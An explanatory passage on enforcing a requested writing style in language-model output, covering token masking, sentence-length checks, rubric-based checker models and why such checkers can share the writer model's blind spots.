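A program can enforce some parts of style. Masking could block the em dashes that GPT-4.1 kept using after Freeburg told it not to, although the model might switch to double hyphens. A program can also measure sentence length and have the model regenerate sections whose sentences are too long. This would be better than forcing a full stop after 20 words, which would often cut a sentence off before it made sense. But a section can pass all these checks and still sound nothing like the author it is meant to imitate.

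For qualities that a program can't measure, Anthropic suggests writing a rubric that lists criteria describing the user's taste, and having separate copies of the model check the work against it. This check can help even if it is unreliable. For example, if 20% of sections lapse from the requested style, and the checker catches 70% of these but also rejects 10% of the good ones, about 8% of the sections it accepts will still contain a lapse.

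The checker may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the text. In Kruthof's tests, the models' own checklists never flagged a violation. Sawant's judge model found more of a blogger's listed traits in the imitations than in the blogger's real posts. Regenerating sections until such a judge approved them could make the writing match the list more closely without making it sound more like the blogger.
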